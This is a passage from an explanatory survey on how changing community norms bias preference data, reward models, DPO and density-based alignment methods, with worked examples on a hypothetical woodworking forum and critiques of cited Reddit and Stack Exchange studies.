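Removal data has a different problem, because moderators can remove only what they find. Suppose 10% of replies on the woodworking forum break the rules and volunteer moderators notice 40% of these, so they remove 4% of all replies. The forum then recruits more moderators, who apply the same standard but notice 80% of violations, and removals double to 8%. This increase is easy to mistake for a stricter norm.

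The missed violations also affect training. In the earlier period, 6% of all replies broke the rules but stayed up, and a developer who assumed that every reply left up had been accepted would label them acceptable. The newspaper data from Justen and colleagues largely avoids this problem because staff checked every comment, but few volunteer communities could do the same.

Deletions can also distort the vote record. If members tend to delete downvoted replies, blunt replies will look more popular in the surviving record than they were. Posts that a model filters out before anyone votes are also missing from the record.

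Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that governance and platform design shape what a community appears to accept, but there seems to be little research on how much deletion or enforcement effort changes the record. A developer would probably have to estimate the effect in its own community, for example by having moderators review a random sample of posts from each period, including posts that nobody reported.

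### Approval as a curve

The return potential model, which the social psychologist Jay Jackson proposed in 1966, gives a more precise way to describe a changed judgment. It represents a norm as a curve, with the degree of some behaviour on the horizontal axis and how much the group approves or disapproves of it on the vertical axis.

For the woodworking forum, the horizontal axis could run from very gentle to very blunt. The early regulars' curve might rise as replies became more direct and fall only once they turned cruel. Its highest point, called the point of maximum return, would mark the degree of bluntness these regulars liked best.

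In an input shift, members write different posts but judge any given kind of post as they did before. For example, they may begin to write gentler replies while approving of each degree of bluntness as much as they used to. In a judgment shift, their standards change, so an equally blunt reply gets more or less approval than before.

### How ValueScope estimates the curve

Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, used comments from 2019 to 2023 to estimate curves for politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length in 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance.

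Plotting the scores of real comments against their bluntness could be misleading, because blunt comments may differ from gentle ones in other ways. The bluntest woodworkers might also be the best carpenters. ValueScope therefore compares different versions of the same comment:

1. A language model rewrites a comment to five degrees of one quality, for example from very rude to very polite. Filters then discard rewrites that aren't fluent or that change the meaning too much.
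2. A classifier compares pairs of comments and picks the one with more of the quality. The share of comparisons that a comment wins gives its position on the horizontal axis.
3. Another model, trained on the community's votes, predicts how many net upvotes each version would get. It reads the comment, the title of the post and the time.
4. The difference in predicted approval between the original and the rewrite, plotted against the difference in degree, gives a point on the curve.

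In an example from ValueScope, rewriting "ty!" as "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and predicted approval from 2 to 5. Both versions express thanks in the same context, so ValueScope attributes the gain in predicted approval to the added formality.

The classifiers for degree agree fairly well with human judgments. Their average F1 scores, which balance false alarms against missed cases, ranged from 74% to 83% across the four topics. The approval predictor is weaker. Given only the text of two comments, it picked the one with the higher score about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the post's title raised this to about 66%, and adding the time raised it to 74%.

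So the time improved predictions more than the title did. This could reflect the advantage of commenting early, differences between times of day, or changes over the years, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish among these explanations. But they suggest that a comment's score depends on much besides its wording.

The curve also depends on predictions about rewritten comments that nobody in the community saw. Annotators familiar with the subreddits thought 71% of the rewrites could appear there, compared with 91% of the original comments. A predictor that ranks real comments reasonably well might still mispredict how members would react to a small change in tone.

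Park and colleagues left out comments that had been deleted or edited, were posted more than a day after the original post, or were less than a day old when the archive was made. These exclusions give cleaner scores, but the curve may be unreliable for behaviour that moderators usually remove. If the only cruel replies left on the woodworking forum are the funny ones, cruelty will look more popular than it was.

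### What changed between 2019 and 2023

Park and colleagues averaged predicted approval over six-month periods to track changes. In r/republican and r/democrats, approval of humour and supportiveness rose steeply around the 2020 US election, then declined until 2023. In r/libertarian, approval of supportiveness rose over the whole period, and the election had less effect.

The finance subreddits resemble the case of the veterans and newcomers. In 2021, members who disliked the atmosphere of r/wallstreetbets founded r/wallstreetbetsnew. The new community increasingly favoured supportive comments over humorous ones, while the original moved in the opposite direction. Some people who wanted a kinder forum had presumably left the original, so its curve could have moved without any remaining member changing their mind. Park and colleagues also suggest that these departures may have influenced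 the original community's culture.

ValueScope can therefore help separate changes in posts from changes in judgment, but it can't show whether a curve moved because different people were voting or because the same people changed their opinions. It also seems to use one approval predictor per community for the whole period. If so, its estimates of change over time depend partly on how well that predictor learned to use dates.

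Park and colleagues also tested whether approval in 2019 and 2020, and the level of agreement about it, could predict which norms would change by 2021 to 2023. Together these explained between 9% and 28% of the variation in the change, depending on the quality. The researchers conclude that norms are more likely to change when members feel strongly but disagree with each other.

That conclusion seems too strong. Change was calculated as earlier approval minus later approval, so a positive number means that approval fell. Any estimate that was unusually high in the first period partly by chance would tend to be lower in the second. High early approval would then appear to predict a decline even if the underlying norms had stayed the same.

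### What standardising can recover

Standardising means recalculating a rate as if the mix of posts or voters had stayed the same. To standardise by voter group, a developer keeps each group's original share of the votes, w₀(g), and uses its acceptance rate in the later period, a₁(g):

A_standardised = Σ_g w₀(g) a₁(g)

In the example with veterans and newcomers, this gives 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%. The standardised rate hasn't fallen, so the change in voters explains the whole drop to 45%.

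Suppose the veterans have also become less tolerant and accept only 60% of blunt replies. The recorded rate falls from 60% to 41.25%, but the standardised rate falls only to 52.5%. On this calculation, changed opinions account for 7.5 percentage points of the drop and the new mix of voters for the other 11.25. If the developer used the later mix of voters as the baseline, changed opinions would account for only 3.75 points. Both answers are valid, because the veterans' change of mind matters less when they cast fewer of the votes.

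Archives often contain what a developer needs to standardise by topic, since they keep the text and date of each post. But the categories must be detailed enough. If "blunt" includes both "you ignored the grain" and "throw the leg out", and the second kind, which is accepted less often, becomes more common, acceptance within the category can fall without any change in judgment. Standardising also doesn't work for a new topic such as laser cutters, which has no old acceptance rate.

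To standardise by voter group, a developer needs to know who voted. In Wikipedia's elections for administrators, votes are public and signed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, analysed 198,275 of these votes from 2003 to 2013, along with the reasons voters gave. They looked for clear votes with thin reasons, such as "per nom", which means the voter agrees with the nominator.

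Late voters gave thinner reasons than early ones. Because each vote had a name, Chen and colleagues could control for every voter's usual habits. Doing so widened the gap between the first and last voters from 0.33 to 0.45 on their scale, so a tendency for less careful people to vote late doesn't explain it. The gap disappeared when they controlled for how much text earlier voters had already written, which suggests that late voters often had little to add.

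A long run of agreement may therefore contain fewer independent judgments than votes. However, Chen and colleagues scored the reasons with word lists and hadn't yet checked the scores against human ratings. A voter who wrote "per nom" may still have examined the candidate carefully. A researcher could use the same records to compare each person's votes over several years and see whether individuals became stricter, although the candidates might have changed too.

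None of this is possible when an archive contains only total scores. A fall in acceptance from 60% to 45% could mean that veterans now cast half as large a share of the votes as before. It could also mean that the mix of voters stayed the same while veterans' acceptance fell from 70% to 55% and newcomers' from 30% to 15%. Both explanations produce the same totals, so collecting more anonymous votes of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

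A developer could use commenters as a stand-in for voters, since archives usually record commenters' names. If newcomers write a growing share of the comments, they may also cast a growing share of the votes. But people who vote without commenting could be quite different from commenters, and they are probably the majority of voters on most sites.

Correcting for display effects also requires detailed records. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) models the chance of an upvote as

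P(upvote) = sigmoid(quality + effects of earlier votes, display position and other influences)

Once a developer has estimated those effects, they can ask what the votes would look like without them. This requires knowing the order of the votes and the state of the page when people cast them, and neither can be recovered from a final score.

A forum's owner can start recording vote times, display positions and coarse voter groups, such as the year a voter joined, without publishing anyone's name. This information can't be recovered for votes already cast anonymously. Asking current members to judge a probe set, a fixed set of old posts, would show what they think now, but not whether the people who voted years ago have changed their minds, unless some of those people took part.

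## How training on past acceptance preserves old norms

Even if every vote in the woodworking forum's archive is a member's own judgment and has a date, a model trained on those votes can keep applying a norm that members have dropped, because standard training ignores the dates.

### What pooled training learns

Pooled training means training on judgments from many periods as if members had made them all at the same time. Take two answers to the question about the cracked table leg, a blunt one (A) and a gentle one (B). Under the old norm, 80% of voters preferred A, and now only 30% do. If 75% of the votes are old, the share of all votes that favour A is

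0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 30% = 67.5%

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns this average. Let p be the share of votes for A, and let d be the gap between the two scores, r(A) − r(B). The average loss on this pair is

−p log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) log sigmoid(−d)

The slope of the loss with respect to d is sigmoid(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where sigmoid(d) = p, or d = log(p / (1 − p)). With p at 67.5%, the gap d is about 0.73 in favour of A, the blunt answer. The reward model therefore ranks the blunt answer first, although 70% of current voters prefer the gentle one. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 67.5% more precise.

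The ranking switches once p falls below 50%. For that to happen, the share of new votes in the pool must exceed

(80% − 50%) / (80% − 30%) = 60%

If the forum had the old norm for six years and gets the same number of votes every year, this takes another nine years.

The same average determines what DPO learns. Setting the slope of its loss to zero gives

π(A|q) / π(B|q) = π_ref(A|q) / π_ref(B|q) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

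The exponent 1/β can turn a modest majority into a strong tendency in the model's answers. The last column below assumes β = 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to write either answer.

| Years since the change | Share of votes that are old | Votes for A in the pool | How often the ideal model writes A |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | About a million times as often as B |
| 2 | 75% | 67.5% | About 1,500 times as often as B |
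| 6 | 50% | 55% | About 7 times as often as B |
| 9 | 40% | 50% | As often as B |
| 12 | 33% | 46.7% | About a quarter as often as B |

Developers usually stop training long before a model reaches this ideal, so real ratios would be much less extreme. But the starting model can also prolong the old norm. If the owner first trained it to imitate the forum's early replies, and it then wrote A four times as often as B, the ideal model would still slightly favour A after twelve years.

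The delay also depends on how the forum's activity changes. If the number of votes grew by 20% a year after the norm changed, the new votes would outweigh the old ones in just over five years. If it fell by 10% a year, they never would. A shrinking forum could therefore keep training its assistant on a norm that none of its remaining members hold.

These calculations assume that a model can't distinguish old votes from new ones. In practice, it may pick up clues to a thread's age in the text, such as a mention of laser cutters, and learn that people judge those threads differently. A question about a cracked table leg could come from any year, so the model would probably predict the average of old and new votes.

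### How other replies affect the switch

The 60% threshold applies to two replies considered alone, but a reward model has to give every reply a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what those scores mean when the data omit something that influenced the votes, which the paper calls hidden context. Examples include preferences that vary with the day or month when the model ignores the date.

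A model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss provably ranks alternatives by their Borda count, the average probability that an alternative beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

This rule can keep an old norm in place even after most votes in the pool oppose it. Suppose the forum's members also vote on a joke about buying a metal table. Early voters all ranked the blunt reply first, the joke second and the gentle reply last. Current voters all rank the gentle reply first, the blunt reply second and the joke last. If 60% of the votes are current, the gentle reply beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. The blunt reply beats the gentle one only 40% of the time but always beats the joke, so it averages 70% and gets the higher score.

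If the blunt and gentle replies were the only options, the model would have switched once current votes passed 50%. Adding the joke raises that threshold to two-thirds, which doubles the wait from six years to twelve if the volume of votes stays constant. If voters ranked the joke differently, adding it could shorten the wait instead. A developer who looks only at votes between the blunt and gentle replies could therefore misjudge which reply the model will favour.

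Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose training a model to predict a range of scores for each reply. When they tested this method on data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, it detected the conflict between the two. On a forum it might flag replies whose reception has changed, but it would presumably also flag replies that have always divided members.

### How the Stanford dataset treats time

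The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits on subjects from baking to law. In each pair, the higher-scoring comment was posted later. Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so a later comment that still scores higher was probably more popular. One line of the documentation reverses this rule, but the other explanations and the data fields are consistent with the order given here.

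The creators therefore used timestamps to correct for one comment's head start over another on the same post, not to separate one year's votes from another's. They split each subreddit's posts into 90% for training, 5% for validation and 5% for testing, without sorting them by date.

A split like this can hide a change in norms, because the test votes contain the same mixture of periods as the training votes. In the woodworking example, a model that always chose the blunt answer would be right on 67.5% of test votes but only 30% of current ones. The dataset includes the time of every comment, so a researcher could instead train on earlier votes and test on later ones.

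The rules for including comments may also keep a change in norms out of the data. SHP keeps a pair only if both comments have a score of at least 2, and every comment starts at 1, so even the comment labelled as less preferred got more upvotes than downvotes. Suppose the woodworkers now dislike blunt replies so much that all of them score below 2. A dataset built by the same rules would contain no recent pairs with blunt replies, so nothing would offset the old pairs in which they won, and the pooled preference for the blunt answer would stay at 80% indefinitely.

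SHP contains only posts from before 2023, but researchers still use it. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) takes preference pairs from four of SHP's subreddits and uses SteamSHP, a reward model trained partly on SHP, to measure alignment. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but a model that reproduced an outdated preference could score well because the training pairs and the reward model both come from the old votes.

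Some methods also use vote counts. *VPO* (2024) uses the scores of both comments to decide how strongly a model should prefer one over the other, which preserves information that a simple label discards. If the scores come from different periods, though, a lopsided vote from 2015 can have more influence than a close one from 2022.

### Reward models for particular communities

Reward models trained on Reddit votes are only moderately accurate even when the training and test votes come from the same period. The 3-billion-parameter SteamSHP model picks the preferred comment in 72.8% of SHP's test pairs, and a version about a quarter of its size does so in 72.0%. According to Stanford's documentation, a model trained on all the subreddits scores between 65% and 80% on individual ones, and a model trained on one subreddit will do poorly on an unrelated one, as when a model trained on cooking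 judges answers about cars.

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise comments that a particular community values. It took 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits and asked models to separate those above the 95th percentile of scores from those below the 70th. It measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. Guessing gives 0.5.

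DialogRPT, an older model trained on votes from across Reddit, reached only 0.59. Separate models trained for each subreddit did best, with an average of 0.74, while one model of the same type trained on all 15 subreddits together reached 0.73. The gap was wider for a simpler type of model, with 0.69 for separate models and 0.65 for the combined one.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that communities need their own models. A difference of 0.01 is weak support for this, since the separate models' results varied by about 0.04 between subreddits. The stronger model may have lost little from pooling because a comment's subject often reveals which subreddit it came from. Comments from different years of one forum probably look more alike, so pooling years could cause a larger loss than pooling communities did.

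The researchers prompted general-purpose models without training them on the votes, and these models did worse. The best of them, GPT-4o, scored 0.62 when given the subreddit's description and the parent comment. With simple prompts, the models missed over 80% of the comments that communities valued. Manual checks showed that GPT-4o often rejected short jokes, swearing and references that only members would understand.

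However, all the comments date from May 2016 to February 2017. A general-purpose model that followed a subreddit's more recent norms could be marked wrong where those norms had changed, and the benchmark can't separate these cases from ordinary mistakes. Goyal and colleagues didn't train on earlier comments and test on later ones because their data covered only about nine months.

Giving a model information about the community can also help. *ComPO* (2024) includes the community as an input during preference training, and both human and model judges preferred the resulting answers. *Handle with CARE* (2026) tested whether models can reproduce the reactions of 207 subreddits and found that describing the community made the simulated attitudes much more accurate, especially for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But *CommunityBench* (2026) found that current models have limited ability to infer community norms.

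These methods account for one kind of hidden context, the identity of the community, but a forum's name doesn't identify which year's norms apply. *ComPO* leaves open how a model could keep learning from its community's feedback. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of online advice, argues that a model aligned with the averaged norms of the internet is misaligned with any concentrated community. An average over a forum's history can fail in the same way. The pooled rate of 67.5%, for example, matched neither the old voters nor the new ones.

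### How density-guided response optimization works

Gerard and Volkova's method, density-guided response optimization (DGRO), uses the replies in a community's archive to create substitutes for preference pairs. It relies on acceptance density, which is how close a response's embedding is to the embeddings of responses the community gave in similar contexts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts get similar numbers.

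For the woodworking forum, the method would work as follows:

1. An existing language model converts every past question and reply into an embedding.
2. For a new question, the method finds the 150 past contexts with the closest embeddings.
3. It estimates how densely the replies to those contexts cluster around each candidate reply.
4. It pairs a candidate in a denser region with one in a sparser region and labels the first as preferred. Gerard and Volkova call these pseudo-pairs, because nobody compared the two replies.
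5. DPO trains the reply assistant on the pseudo-pairs as if members had voted on them.

The third step uses a kernel density estimate. For a candidate reply r and the n replies to nearby contexts, the general form is

density(r) = (1/n) Σ K(e(r), e(r_i))

where e(r) is the embedding of r and K is a measure of closeness that is high for similar embeddings and near zero for distant ones. The sum has one term for each past reply, and none of the terms depends on the reply's age.

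### Why density favours whatever accumulated longest

Suppose the forum gets 100 replies a year to questions like the one about the table leg. Under the old norm, 80 were blunt and 20 gentle. Now 30 are blunt and 70 gentle. If the two kinds form separate and equally tight clusters, the density around each cluster is proportional to its number of replies.

After six years of the old norm and two of the new, the archive holds 540 blunt replies and 260 gentle ones, so a blunt candidate gets a higher density than a gentle one. The numbers become equal only after nine years of the new norm, at 750 each. Pooled votes produce the same delay, although this method counts replies.

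The delay could be much longer if blunt replies resemble each other more than gentle ones do. There are few ways to say "You ignored the grain" but many ways to console someone. If closeness averaged 0.6 among blunt replies and 0.4 among gentle ones, gentle replies would have to outnumber blunt ones by 1.5 to 1, which would take 24 years.

Restricting the search to similar contexts can make the problem worse. If most questions about hand tools came in the forum's early years, nearly all of the 150 nearest contexts might be old, even if most of the archive is recent. A search for laser cutter questions would return mainly recent threads. The assistant could then answer questions about chisels bluntly and questions about laser cutters gently, for reasons current members would not recognise.

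The density method may also miss a judgment shift entirely if its pool includes replies that members disliked. Suppose people keep writing 80 blunt replies a year, but members now downvote them. The archive would still fill up with blunt replies, so the method would keep preferring them. Removing the downvoted replies from the pool would let the method detect the change, but the accepted replies from earlier years would still delay its adjustment.

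### How well density predicts votes

Gerard and Volkova first tested whether they could use density to identify the preferred comment in SHP's pairs without the labels. They compared DGRO's local density with a version based on 1,000 random replies from across the subreddit, and with SteamSHP, which was trained on labelled votes. The numbers are the percentages of pairs each method ranked correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

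| Subreddit | Local density | Random replies | SteamSHP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| r/askhr | 71 | 68 | 75 |
| r/askbaking | 60 | 53 | 65 |
| r/askculinary | 57 | 51 | 72 |
| r/askhistorians | 72 | 60 | 74 |
| r/changemyview | 61 | 57 | 68 |
| r/asksocialscience | 64 | 59 | 80 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 65 | 49 | 72 |

Local density beat random replies in every subreddit, so looking at similar contexts helps. It was 2 points behind the supervised model in r/askhistorians, 15 behind in r/askculinary and 16 behind in r/asksocialscience. Gerard and Volkova write that it approaches the supervised model's performance, which is fair for the first subreddit but not the other two.

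Density was more accurate on pairs where voters agreed more strongly, as measured by the ratio between the two comments' scores. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.48 across all subreddits and reached 0.90 in r/asksciencefiction. The paper describes the correlation as significant in five of the seven subreddits, but the p-values it reports are below 0.05 in only four.

This result suggests that density would be least reliable while a norm is changing. When half a forum's voters still like bluntness and the other half have turned against it, the scores of blunt and gentle replies will often be close. A developer would then get the least accurate pseudo-pairs when a record of current preferences would be most useful.

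Depending on the subreddit, the method reached 95% of its peak accuracy with between 50 and 1,450 pairs. This suggests that it needs little data, which would make it practical to discard old replies and use only recent ones. But reaching 95% of the peak is easy where the peak is low. In r/askculinary the peak was 57%, so 95% of it is an accuracy of 54%, only 4 points better than guessing.

### How DGRO compares with fine-tuning

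Gerard and Volkova then trained language models on pseudo-pairs for eating disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and for communities on VKontakte that document conflicts. They compared DGRO with an unmodified model, a model given examples of community replies in its prompt, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the community's text. Three commercial language models judged which answers were more relevant and authentic.

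DGRO won 72% to 81% of comparisons with the unmodified model and 60% to 66% of those with the prompted model. Its advantage over supervised fine-tuning was smaller, with win rates of 54% to 58%. For the Reddit community, the win rate against fine-tuning is 58.8% in the paper's text but 53.8% in its results table, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The table's figure would be a very slight advantage, and the gap between the two figures is larger than the margin of error.

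The judge models are a reasonable substitute for experts on a large test. Their combined verdict matched the experts' majority on about 78% of the 200 examples that three experts per community also assessed. However, the judges used real replies from the community as a reference, and they assessed authenticity by consistency with the community's characteristic tone. If that tone had changed since people wrote the replies, an assistant that copied the old tone could still win.

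DGRO can also produce meaningless pairs when no candidate resembles what the community usually writes. In one example from the paper, a member argued that people could safely get the drug semaglutide from reputable compounding pharmacies. DGRO ranked a general description of the keto diet above a confused question about the semaglutide shortage, although neither was a suitable reply. A new norm could cause similar errors in its first months, because the archive would contain few replies that follow it.

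### Whether density measures approval or typicality

Gerard and Volkova tested density on SHP using a pool of past replies that included both the preferred and the less preferred comment from each pair. Density in such a pool measures how typical a reply is of what people write. It predicts votes only to the extent that members like typical replies, so it is closer to a measure of descriptive norms than of injunctive ones.

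Density is more accurate when voters agree more. Gerard and Volkova argue that it therefore captures real judgments, since a fixed bias towards certain replies wouldn't explain this pattern. The pattern is evidence against a bias unrelated to votes, but density could still be measuring how typical a reply is of the community, since voters may agree most strongly when one reply is typical and the other is badly out of place.

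The distinction matters little while people mostly write what others approve of, but after a judgment shift, replies can remain typical for years after members have stopped liking them. A researcher could check how well DGRO works after such a shift by estimating density from one period and testing it on votes from a later one. The reported experiments include no such test. They use SHP's existing split for the votes, and the comparisons in other communities don't separate earlier replies from later ones.

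Gerard and Volkova recommend DGRO only for stable communities with established norms and enough data. They say rapidly evolving communities still need explicit human supervision, and they ask anyone who deploys DGRO to monitor for drift. Giving recent judgments more weight, as Son and colleagues do for DPO, might shorten the delay before a model reflects new norms, but it wouldn't make typical replies popular.

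## How quickly models trained on past decisions lose accuracy

A model that keeps applying an old norm becomes less accurate as the community's norms change, but a developer will notice only by testing it on recent judgments. Published results range from a steep decline within a year to no clear trend over several years. Most of these tests can't show whether people's judgments changed or people just started posting about new things.

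### Why a random split overstates future accuracy

Developers measure accuracy by holding some labelled posts back from training and testing the model on them. In a random split, they pick the test posts at random from the whole archive. In a time-ordered split, they train the model on posts from before a cut-off date and test it on later ones.

As with the Stanford dataset, a random split can hide a change in norms by mixing old and new votes in the test. It also exposes the model to future topics during training. Suppose a new glue goes on sale in June and the woodworkers argue about it all month. A random split puts most of those threads in the training data, so the model has already learned which answers about the glue were well received. A model that the forum was using in June would have had no such examples.

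*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls this problem temporal bias and says that any study that makes claims about future performance needs a time-ordered split. In *SEROA* (2026), a study of software that identifies online services from encrypted network traffic, three models each scored above 90% on a random split but only about 75% on a time-ordered one. The correct labels in that study don't depend on a community's judgment, so a model can evidently lose this much accuracy without any change in norms.

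Dates can also leak into a dataset through the way researchers collect it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a set of Reddit posts in which the removed posts spanned eleven months, while the kept posts in each subreddit spanned only one to six days. The names of recent news events therefore helped a model tell the two groups apart, so part of its apparent skill was recognising a post's date. A random split wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the test posts had the same flaw. The researchers fixed it by sampling kept posts evenly from all eleven months.

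A single time-ordered split can mislead too. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), a study of classifiers for malicious Android apps, uses the term "temporal luck" for results that depend on which period the researchers chose. On the woodworking forum, a model trained on the blunt early years would look up to date if it were tested on data from November, when the building contest makes bluntness popular again. Testing with several cut-off dates would reduce this risk.

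### The German newspaper study

Justen and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on their 256,173 moderated newspaper comments. They trained one classifier on comments from the first year, up to November 2019, and another on an equal number from the whole period, up to June 2020. They tested both classifiers on the same comments from the last eight months, none of which had been used to train either one.

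The researchers measured the classifiers' performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged comments that moderators had rejected) and recall (the share of rejected comments that the classifier flagged). The classifier trained on the whole period scored 0.632, and the one trained on the first year scored 0.590. A random split would therefore have overstated future performance by about 0.04 on average, but the gap varied a lot from month to month.

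| Test month | F1, trained on whole period | F1, trained on first year | Recall, trained on first year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.661 |
| December 2019 | 0.672 | 0.621 | 0.653 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.655 |
| February 2020 | 0.636 | 0.593 | 0.622 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.603 |
| April 2020 | 0.617 | 0.532 | 0.603 |
| May 2020 | 0.624 | 0.537 | 0.613 |
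| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.605 |

Accuracy fell most sharply in March 2020, when the pandemic began to dominate the news. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in comments from January and February and 3,019 times in comments from March and April. The classifiers used the frequencies of 3,000 common words and two-word phrases, so the older classifier had learned nothing about the pandemic's vocabulary.

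The F1 scores probably exaggerate the decline. In some months F1 is lower than both precision and recall, which can happen only if the scores are averages over accepted and rejected comments. If the averages weight both groups equally, the share of comments that were rejected affects F1 but not recall, and recall fell only from 0.661 to 0.605. Justen and colleagues balanced the two groups across the whole dataset, so that share could still have varied by month and lowered F1.

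In a second experiment, they divided the comments into five four-month periods, trained a classifier on each and tested it on all the others. Classifiers lost up to 0.31 in F1 on comments from later periods, but little or nothing on earlier ones. The researchers suggest that news coverage builds on older stories, so recent comments still contain much of the older vocabulary.

This asymmetry is also evidence against judgment shift as the main cause. If moderators had changed their minds about a tenth of all comments, a classifier trained on the new decisions would misjudge about as many old comments as an old classifier would misjudge new ones. New words mainly cause errors when an old classifier judges new comments. Still, the experiment can't rule out that moderators became stricter about some subjects during the pandemic.

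Word-frequency classifiers are old technology, but the performance of more flexible models can also decline. Justen and colleagues cite an earlier study of abusive Italian tweets that tested BERT, a language model from 2018, against a simpler classifier. Over six months of test data, BERT's F1 score fell by 0.227 and the simpler classifier's fell by 0.284.

### A year of Stack Exchange questions

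*From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) reports a steeper decline. The researchers needed a classifier to predict which Stack Exchange questions would attract many views, so they trained BERT on questions from April to July 2024 on five sites about programming, mathematics, Ubuntu, English and LaTeX. They counted questions in the top 40% for views as engaging and those in the bottom 40% as unengaging, and left out the rest.

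They measured performance with ROC-AUC, the same measure as the AUROC that Goyal and colleagues used. Here it is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen engaging question above a randomly chosen unengaging one. Unlike F1, it doesn't depend on how common each kind of question is.

Over 52 weeks, the classifier's ROC-AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45. Random guessing gives 0.5, so by the end the classifier ranked pairs incorrectly more often than correctly.

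The classifier's score below 0.5 suggests that some features once associated with many views had become associated with few. For instance, a question about a common Python error might once have drawn many programmers who now ask a chatbot. If the new questions had merely been unfamiliar, the classifier's ranking should have drifted towards guesswork, which would score 0.5.

In the notation used earlier, that would be a change in p(y|x), because the same question would get a different label. But it wouldn't be a change in norms, because someone can open a question without approving of it. For the woodworking forum, the result would suggest that predictions of which threads will be popular might become inaccurate within a year. It would be much weaker evidence about predictions of which replies members find too harsh.

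The way the researchers computed the labels may also have contributed. They adjusted view counts to make them comparable across weeks, and they list twenty sample questions with extreme adjusted counts. The ten with high counts all date from May 2025, and the ten with low counts all date from September 2024. This would be very unlikely if the adjustment had removed the effect of the date.

Fono and colleagues also retrained the classifier every 13 weeks on all the data collected so far. Its score stayed mostly between 0.65 and 0.70, with peaks of around 0.80 in the weeks of retraining. Adding recent data restored the accuracy, but much of each gain soon disappeared. They attribute the decay to changes in language, topics and user behaviour without separating them. Because retraining helps with all three, we can't tell from the recovery which of them caused the decay.

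### Language models on later posts

Large language models are trained on far more text than these classifiers, so new vocabulary might reduce their accuracy less. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 that annotators had labelled as hateful or not. The models received no examples from the dataset, so the test measures how well general-purpose models classify posts from different years, not how a model's accuracy changes over time after training on one community's decisions.

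Most models did worse on hateful posts from later years. GPT-4o's F1 score for these posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, and FLAN-T5-xl, an open model from Google, fell from 0.75 to 0.56. Scores for non-hateful posts often rose. Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring toxicity, did not decline steadily. Its F1 for hateful posts was 0.49 in 2017, 0.35 in 2018, 0.51 in 2021 and 0.44 in 2022.

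Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older meanings of words such as "gammon", which used to mean only a kind of ham and is now also a political insult. A change in the mix of posts may explain more of the decline. The smallest version of FLAN-T5 recognised no hateful posts in any year and seems to have labelled nearly everything as non-hateful. For a model that does this, F1 on non-hateful posts depends only on their share of the sample, p:

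F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Its F1 of 0.67 in 2017 implies that about 50% of the posts were non-hateful, and its 0.83 in 2022 implies about 71%. The share of hateful posts therefore fell from about 50% to about 29%, which lowers F1 for the hateful class even if a model recognises hateful posts as well as before.

These shares and GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while the share of non-hateful posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31% to 36%. The change in the mix of posts alone would have lowered its F1 for hateful posts from 0.762 to about 0.635. Its F1 actually fell to 0.603, so the mix accounts for roughly four-fifths of the fall.

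Judgment shift is also unlikely to explain the rest. The dataset appeared in 2023, so annotators presumably labelled posts from all six years within a short time and by one standard. If they did, the results can't show how accurate the models would have been when judged by the changing standards of Reddit's members. Di Bonaventura and colleagues say they did not try to separate the different kinds of change.

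Their second experiment does isolate vocabulary. It used 341 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used a new word or an older one with the same meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their answer in more than 10% of pairs, GPT-4o in about 9%, and Perspective API in 3%. Since the meaning stayed the same, these changes were errors caused by the new vocabulary.

Models trained on one community's own decisions might lose accuracy at a different rate, but few studies seem to have tested this. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on comments that moderators of 15 subreddits had removed or kept between May 2016 and February 2017. The best type of model agreed with the moderators on 78% of test comments on average, compared with 66% for GPT-4o. But the test comments came from the same period, and the researchers say that changing norms could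 make the models less accurate on newer removals. *The Language of Approval* (2025), which predicts positive feedback from a post's wording, covers only five months and doesn't test later periods either.

Zhan and colleagues also ran the May and August 2024 releases of GPT-4o on the same comments and compared the results with the same moderator decisions. Recall fell from 55.7% to 44.7%. Only the model had changed, so the update caused the whole drop. A forum that relied on a commercial model could easily mistake such a drop for a change in its members' norms.

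### When people judge the same thing twice

Researchers can test for judgment shift more directly by asking people the same question at different times. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Their analysis covers 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session.

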